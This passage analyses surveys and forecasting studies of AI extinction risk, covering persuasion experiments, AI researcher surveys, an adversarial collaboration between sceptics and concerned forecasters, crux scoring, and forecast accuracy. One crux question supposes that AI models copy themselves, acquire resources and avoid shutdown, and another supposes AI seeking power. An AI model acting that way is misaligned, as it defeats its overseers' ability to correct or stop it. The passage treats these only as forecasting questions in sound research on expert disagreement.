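The safety researchers knew some machine-learning concepts less well, including Markov random fields, a way of modelling the dependencies among many variables. The natural explanation is that people study what their work requires, and this applies equally well to the safety concepts.

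### Two attempts to change people's minds

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned short texts, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

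Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field sees this as a sign that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The experiment was too small to establish that, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a comparison between one warning and the WIRED article would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.7 points or larger. That is 40% of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated, which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

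A longer event did coincide with a change in estimates. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

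People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 20% in the last row is based on two people, so it is weak evidence about experts. The difference between newcomers and people who had heard a great deal is better supported. Experienced people may change little because they have already taken most of the arguments into account, rather than because they are stubborn. Suppose two people start at 50%, one with 5 units of evidence and the other with 45. If the talk adds 2 units that point to 90%, and both take a weighted average, the first moves to 61% and the second to 52%.

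The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. An hour with a persuasive speaker may have taught them the conclusions but not the difficulties behind them, which would put them in the confident middle of MacKenzie's certainty trough. Their greater confidence may therefore not be evidence against the idea that learning reveals more ways to be wrong. Familiarity with AI had no clear relationship with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards the less familiar people gave higher estimates.

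There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who had just heard a warning may have felt some pressure to sound worried, although their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to 22%. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate started at around 50%, far above AI researchers' estimates.

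The order of the questions may have exaggerated the effect of familiarity. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. Someone whose view had just changed a lot might conclude that they had known very little, even if they would have rated their knowledge higher an hour earlier.

### What thousands of AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. We can use the results to compare researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI with those who had hardly considered them. The answers are now three years old, so they show what researchers thought in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

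Each participant received one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the averages and standard deviations. The last column below is calculated from these using the law of total variance.

| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Disagreement's share of total variance |
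|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 39% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 43% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 40% |

The researchers disagreed a great deal, but about 60% of the total variance came from individual researchers' uncertainty about their own estimates. Many were unsure whether AI would turn out well or badly. On a separate question, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

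Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the outcomes the general question covers. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a higher median and a higher mean. The survey assigned the questions at random, and the 3.2-point difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a particular danger probably made it easier to imagine.

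This wording effect is about as large as the difference associated with having thought about the subject. On the extinction questions, researchers who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had given them little or very little thought. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI's impact because they are concerned, so the four-point difference doesn't measure the effect of thinking.

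It also disappears when the question is asked differently. Participants divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in both groups. But another table in the paper shows 71% of the more thoughtful group giving that outcome over 10%, compared with 34% of the less thoughtful group. The two results can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised data, so someone could use it to find the error.

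AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives "It has come up in conversation a few times" in its *FAQ* as an example of thinking a little about the subject. If AI researchers who have thought that little about AI risk already put it at 5%, long exposure to the arguments can't be the only reason the field considers it substantial. These researchers may have learned enough from their work to make an estimate, or they may have chosen a small round number without much reflection.

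Participants with more experience in their field were slightly less concerned. Of all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with at least twenty. People who started decades ago may differ from recent entrants in many other ways, so experience may not be the cause. But thinking about AI's social impact and working on AI for a long time appear to be associated with different views, so a survey that counted both as "expertise" could find no relationship between expertise and concern.

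When the survey asked the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field suggests nearly the opposite, that scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research. People on either side can easily believe that their opponents would agree with them if they knew more.

### Asking the same question again

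Grace and colleagues had asked many of the same questions in 2022. Researchers then gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the later survey, that date moved up to 2047. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI advances hardly changed, with the median staying at 5% and the mean rising from 15.7% to 16.2%. A year of striking news seems to have changed researchers' views on when advanced AI would arrive more than on whether it would cause extinction.

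In the question with five outcomes, however, the mean chance of an extremely bad one fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Most of the 2023 participants were new, because that survey covered more conferences and had almost four times as many respondents. The change therefore describes AI researchers as a population and can't show how many individuals changed their minds. On a chart of the forecasts, the band around the average is thinner for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that this is only because more people answered, which made the average more precise, so it isn't a sign of growing agreement. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

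LEAP can follow individuals. When its specialists and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 on the ten-level scale for a second time, the Forecasting Research Institute also got repeat answers from the public:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Specialists and superforecasters moved closer together, but both groups moved away from the public. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64, so the panel as a whole did not clearly converge.

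The specialists also came to agree more about the most likely outcome. The share who considered level 8, a "technology of the century", most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Small revisions can produce such a change. For example, someone who gives 31% to level 7 and 30% to level 8 has to move only one percentage point from level 7 to level 8 to make level 8 their most likely outcome. Among superforecasters, the most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8.

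Specialists who agreed on the most likely level were still unsure of it. In spring 2026 they gave level 8 an average chance of only 35%, levels 9 and 10 another 35% together, and lower levels the remaining 30%. Someone could have moved closer to their colleagues' view over those nine months and still have been about as unsure as before. To find out whether individual ranges narrowed, the institute would need to compare the spread of each person's probabilities in the two surveys.

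Shared news about AI is one possible reason for the upward shift, and some of it arrived while panelists were answering. The second survey was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On 8 May, the evaluator METR published a result showing that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person about three hours. The figure had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Two people who answered a week apart could have had different information without either having studied the subject more deeply.

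The public's forecasts hardly changed over the same months, so the news alone can't fully explain why specialists and superforecasters changed theirs. Those two groups may have followed the news more closely or better understood what it implied. They may also have looked at one another's forecasts, since the institute had published the first round. If superforecasters saw that specialists expected a bigger impact and moved towards them, the groups would converge without anyone learning anything new about AI itself. Superforecasters may have shifted more because they had more to learn, but practised forecasters may also be readier to revise a number.

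Comparisons over time are reliable only when the question stays the same. In another LEAP survey in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median specialist said 62%. In the XPT in 2022, superforecasters had given much lower estimates than specialists for extinction and catastrophe caused by AI. Superforecasters may have become more worried since then, or they may equally have thought all along that AI would cause serious accidents but never threaten humanity.

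### How to tell learning from selection

A better study would follow people from before they enter the field. Suppose a year-long course in AI safety has more suitable applicants than places and chooses among them by lottery. Everyone gives their estimates before the draw and again a year later. The results might look like this:

| | Before the course | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Students who did not apply | 5% | 8% |
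| Applicants who lost the lottery | 15% | 18% |
| Applicants who won a place | 15% | 20% |

A single survey at the end of the course would show that trainees put the risk 12 points higher than other students. Ten of those points existed before the course, which added only two. Estimates in all three groups also rose by three points for reasons unrelated to the course, such as news that everyone saw, so someone who had followed only the trainees would have credited the course with five points instead of two.

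The same study could test whether learning widens a person's range, which none of the studies above measured directly. Participants would need to give low, middle and high estimates of several quantities, such as the date of some AI milestone or the growth rate in 2040. Some questions should resolve within a year or two, because a narrower range is an improvement only if it still contains the outcome as often as it should. A short knowledge test would measure expertise better than asking people how familiar they feel, since beginners may not know how much they are missing.

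Researchers could also randomly assign people to either a course on AI safety or an equally long course on how AI models work. If Field is right about unfamiliarity, the safety course should raise sceptics' estimates more. If understanding the engineering makes people less worried, the course on how models work should lower their estimates. Teachers' views would affect the result, so each course should include the best arguments against its usual conclusions and have several teachers.

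The analysis has to include everyone who won a place, even those who quit. Suppose ten people start the course with an estimate of 10%. Halfway through, five decide the arguments are weak and leave, still at 10%, while the other five finish at 30%. The average is then 30% among graduates but 20% among everyone who started. A survey of the graduates alone would overstate the increase and miss the new 20-point gap between those who left and those who stayed.

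## What happens when informed people argue at length

In the XPT, AI specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with cash prizes for helpful comments, but neither group persuaded the other much about AI. At the end, the specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups had often agreed about AI in the near future, so different short-term forecasts don't easily explain the gap.

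The debate may have been less thorough than its length suggests. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem of the tournament, said teams posted fewer comments and messages as it went on. Peter McCluskey, the worried superforecaster, wrote that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. He thought part of the problem was that nobody made the case for concern well.

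### A second attempt with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a follow-up partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The project ran through April and May 2023.

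The 11 members of the sceptical group, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the first candidates. Several of the concerned participants also had good public records on short-run forecasts, so the project did not simply compare knowledgeable people with skilled forecasters.

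The organisers paid participants by the hour and asked for three to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why advanced AI could make this the most important century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone debated on a forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks, where each tried to summarise the other's view. Most of the extra reading argued for concern, so it should have raised the sceptics' estimates if they were low because the sceptics didn't know the arguments.

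Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Highest and lowest at the end | 55% and 2.4% | 2% and 0.0001% |
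| Raised their estimate | 0 | 5 |
| Lowered it | 6 | 4 |
| Did not change it | 5 | 1 |

(The remaining sceptic only corrected a typing error.)

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the individual forecasts suggest that the debate had little to do with it. The same person was in the middle of the concerned group both times, and went from 25% to 20% because people were taking AI risk more seriously than that person had expected. The group's median therefore fell because one person reacted to events outside the project. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to respond.

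Two other concerned participants cited the public or political response, and one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. That change accounts for more than half the fall in the group's average. It is also the main reason the concerned participants' estimates moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from about 19 points to 14. Of the other three who lowered their estimates, one had found that early humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than the participant had thought. Another gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, and the third gave no reason.

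One sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Under the rules of probability, a coherent person can't expect to become more worried on average, so the sceptic concluded that their forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten. This raised it from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, which hardly affected the gap in percentage points.

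### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the remaining gap: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

To test the first, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly listed fast progress, the difficulty of making AI safe, and incentives for companies to be careless. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied.

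In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the first argument on the concerned group's list was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader commenting on the paper noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left this argument out. The sceptics may have understood the separate arguments without seeing that their opponents started from the assumption that things would go badly.

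Rosenberg and colleagues describe the evidence against poor engagement as "moderate" in their main discussion and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people who can list an opponent's arguments may still be unable to reason from the opponent's starting point. Still, after a median of 80 hours, it is hard to argue that the sceptics gave low estimates because they hadn't heard about the risks.

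### How to score a crux

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, mostly events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

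Suppose Ana puts the risk at 20%. She gives some event a 25% chance and would go to 32% if it happened. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 16%, because the two have to average out to her present view:

0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%

Ana would move 12 points in one case and 4 in the other, so her expected move is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points. An event that would move her further can be a worse crux if it is unlikely. If something would take her to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, her expected move is 1.4 points.

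Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this score, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published values match the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

They compare each crux with a crystal ball that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens and so reduce entropy to zero. Ana's crux is worth only 2.8% of a crystal ball, despite an expected move of 6 points, because small changes in probability reduce entropy, like variance, very little.

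A second score measures whether the answer would bring two people's estimates closer. Suppose Ben puts the risk at 1% and gives the same event a 5% chance. He would raise his estimate of the risk to 5% if the event happened and lower it to about 0.8% if it didn't. Ana and Ben are 19 points apart now. They would be 27 points apart if the event happened and about 15 if it didn't.

To average these two gaps, we need one probability for the event, but Ana says 25% and Ben says 5%. The organisers' method takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is about 12% as a probability. The expected gap is then 16.6 points, so resolving the crux would close about 13% of the disagreement.

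Ana's probabilities imply that, on average, Ben's estimate will rise from 1% to 1.8% and hers will stay at 20%. Ben's imply that Ana's will fall to 16.8% and his will stay at 1%. If they agreed on how likely the crux event was, the expected gap would still be 19 points. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between two people, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely it is.

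An ideal crux would be an event that one person expects and the other doesn't, but whose implications they agree on. For example, two people who give an AI outcome probabilities of 1% and 40% might both move to about 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and both fall below 1% if it didn't. Their whole disagreement would then be about whether the explosion will happen, and finding out would resolve it.

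### The best cruxes they found

None of the real cruxes came close to that. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic.

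Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, identified by the aliases Yael and Blake:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptical) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk if it happens | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

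On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between Yael and Blake, or roughly one percentage point. They would both move in the same direction, and the gap would narrow mainly if the finding never came and Yael became less worried.

The two groups cared about different evidence. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would be swayed most by people like themselves changing their minds, presumably because that would be a sign of convincing new evidence. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if the safety researchers became less worried. Learning whether those researchers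 had halved their estimates would therefore be expected to widen the gap for a typical pair by about 10%.

Some popular topics would not change the median estimate in either group, including whether US economic growth averages at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the law requires AI systems to be tested before release. The wording of the questions may sometimes be the reason. Participants cared about whether AI systems tend to seek power, but a question about published demonstrations of such behaviour had no effect on the median person, partly because some thought the demonstrations would be easy to produce.

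If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. That is 13 times the original estimate but still far below the concerned group's. The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect their estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because that alone would make their present estimate more than 0.1%.

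Short-term expectations therefore explain little of the disagreement, at least when the questions are taken one at a time. Several answers together could explain more. If ten cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would close about 40% of the original gap. The real figure would probably be lower because many of the cruxes are related. The organisers did not ask how people would respond to combinations.

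The scores are also shaky. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AIs killing people, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if such killings happened was 37%. For a similar question that they considered for about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were responding. If people can't predict what will change their minds, a crux that looks weak now could turn out to matter.

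### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. (The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.) These are the medians for progressively broader questions:

| Harm caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
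|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Including less extreme harms in the definition removes most of the disagreement measured as a ratio, but widens the gap in percentage points beyond the 20 points for existential catastrophe. The gap falls below 20 points only when the deadline moves from 2100 to 3023. The concerned group expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over a longer period, with median estimates of 12% for 2100–2200 and 20% for the eight centuries after that.

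The sceptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

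The groups agree less about the next thousand years than their totals suggest, because they were worried about different things. Of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century, about 6.5 points came from futures in which most people survive but live badly. The concerned group gave much more weight to extinction. The sceptics' medians for the three periods also add up to almost 40%, but their median chance of avoiding all these harms for a thousand years was 70%, which leaves only 30%. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up, but the gap shows how rough the estimates are. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and a sceptic who gives 20% to the distant future may mean only that anything could happen by then.

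Even so, "sceptical" can be a misleading label. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high. Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 25 can therefore still agree that governments should act.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement is a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. Concerned participants compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than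 themselves.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi traced the gap to whether people treat success or failure as the default. Suppose five independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met. If extinction requires all five, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Two people could therefore give every condition a 50% chance and still be 94 percentage points apart. Debating the conditions one by one would not help them, because they disagree about what happens if one is not met.

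Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this is really a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, since trusting them only about AI could be special pleading. Another suggested that these participants have to rely on such arguments, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while people who expect a break with history have to explain why it will come. A third replied that this does not make the arguments more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

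The project can't settle this, because everyone debated the same subject. If concerned participants also trusted long arguments about, say, economics or medicine, and sceptics also distrusted them, that would be evidence of a general difference in outlook. Researchers could then check whether trusting or distrusting such arguments leads to more accurate forecasts.

### How people can share evidence and still disagree

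In theory, rational people should not be able to "agree to disagree". As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that Bayesian agents must assign a claim the same probability if they have the same priors (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence) and if their priors, current probabilities and rationality are all common knowledge. This means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The agents don't need to share all their evidence, because they can infer enough about it from one another's probabilities.

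The 22 participants knew one another's estimates, but they probably did not meet the other conditions. Their priors seem to have been very different, and Bayes' rule does not determine which prior is right for an event that has never happened. Many also doubted the other side's reasoning. If Ben thinks Ana's method is unreliable, her estimate of 20% gives him little evidence.

People who start from different probabilities can agree on what the evidence means and still move further apart in percentage points. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Carl, a sceptic, puts it at 0.1%. They see a result that both consider five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by five, which takes Ana to 56% and Carl to 0.5%. The gap grows from 20 points to 55, although both have reasoned correctly. A reassuring result of the same strength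 would instead have taken them to 4.8% and 0.02%, narrowing the gap to less than 5 points. Moving Carl from 0.1% to 80% would take evidence about 4,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which a debate is unlikely to provide.

People may also disagree about which way the evidence points. The organisers asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group was split six to five. Vincent and Stella, both members of that group, would move in opposite directions. Vincent's estimate would rise from 30% to 60%, because AI that can transform the economy probably has a lot in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella's would fall from 10% to 1%. The question counted only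 production under human control, so Stella took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI. The gap between their estimates would widen from 20 percentage points to 59.

People may also defend a view because their friends or colleagues hold it, or because they have built a career on it. Scientists who work with their opponents don't often switch sides either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One participant said that people just open their minds a little wider. None of the scholars said that the results favoured the other side.

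Those scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, so people whose collaborations collapsed are missing. Most of them had also collected new data to test their disagreement, while the AI forecasters had mainly arguments, and most of their cruxes would not resolve until 2030. The forecasters' small change in views is therefore unsurprising and only weak evidence of stubbornness.

### The limits of a small, polarised group

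The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how much informed people disagree in general. A random sample might include many people with estimates of 3% or 5% who could be persuaded in either direction. The sceptics had also already taken part in the XPT and still gave estimates below 1%. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher would not have qualified, so the sceptical group was a hard test for persuasion.

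The two groups were also closer than their medians suggest. At the end of the project, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. Within the concerned group, estimates differed by a factor of 23. Participants often disagreed about cruxes with members of their own group, so the project may have captured many views of AI risk rather than two.

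With 11 people on each side, one participant can change a median, as one did in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues tested their ranking of cruxes by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same participants. A few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the others could easily have been due to chance.

The study also had no comparison group of similar people who gave forecasts in April and again in May 2023 without talking to the other side. If such a group had stayed at 25%, the discussions might have influenced the forecasts more than the participants said, perhaps by making people pay more attention to the news.

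The participants gave a single probability for existential catastrophe, with no range around it. Many said their long-run forecasts were speculative and that they had little confidence in them. Someone could have started and finished the project at 20% but become much less sure of that estimate after hearing the sceptics' objections, or more sure after finding answers to them. The organisers could have detected such a change by asking at the start and the end how far each person expected their estimate to move over the following year.

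## Whose forecasts have held up so far

The XPT's participants hardly changed their views over months of argument, but 38 of their forecasting questions had answers by mid-2025, so we can now compare their accuracy. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as specialists answering in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance.

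A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Some mix of knowledge, practice and effort therefore helps a lot. It is hard to say which matters most, because participants had months to work on their forecasts and the public sample did not take part in the tournament.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule gets these almost perfectly right, while someone who gives each rare event a 5% chance loses a little accuracy every time. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.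 There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

So people scored well overall mostly by expecting little to happen, which makes those scores weak evidence of who is good at foreseeing upheaval. The AI questions are more useful for that, because a lot did happen in AI.

### What the XPT's participants expected from AI

Participants forecast how well AI would do on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). They also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

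| | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. If the figures for the three tests are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the superforecasters' middle range (25th to 75th percentile) missed all three results. The specialists' range missed the MATH result, had the MMLU result right at its edge and contained the QuALITY result. The olympiad result came earlier than even the specialists' 10th percentile. Wider ranges would have included more of these outcomes, but every miss underestimated progress, so the more natural correction is to shift the central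 forecasts toward faster progress.

### Why four AI results are weak evidence of skill

One measure of the specialists' advantage is how much these results should shift our trust toward them. Under Bayes' rule, someone who began by trusting both groups equally would multiply the four ratios in the table. The product is about 65, so the odds would be about 65 to 1 that the specialists had the more accurate view of AI.

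That calculation wrongly treats the four results as independent. MATH and the olympiad both consist of competition mathematics, and larger models and better training raised scores on all the tests together. In the extreme case, either AI progress would be fast and all four things would happen, or it would be slow and none would. If the superforecasters had given fast progress a 9.7% chance and the specialists had given it 24.6%, the four results together would favour the specialists by only 2.5 to 1.

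The true figure is somewhere between 2.5 and 65, probably nearer the low end. Adding more correlated questions soon stops helping, just as adding more correlated forecasters does. If a forecaster's errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.8, four questions give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred AI benchmarks would give only as much as 1.25. To learn whether someone forecasts well in general, we need results on subjects that don't all depend on how fast AI advances.

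The order reversed on the XPT's climate questions, where superforecasters were closer than specialists. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

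Specialists in AI and in climate technology both expected faster technological change than superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters, and the climate specialists less accurate. The AI specialists may have understood their field better, but it is equally possible that both groups were optimistic about the technologies they work on, and that AI happened to advance quickly. Such optimism would arise if people who expect a technology to advance quickly are more likely to work on it.

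### FrontierMath and the ranges in LEAP

The LEAP survey allows a more direct test of whether people's ranges were wide enough. In mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues had participants forecast the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score participants saw was 19%. The table gives each group's median forecast, with its typical 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets.

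| | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | 27% (20–35%) |
| End of 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | 38% (28–50%) |
| End of 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | 50% (36–65%) |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as specialists. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. That is just inside the typical range of specialists' forecasts and above the public's.

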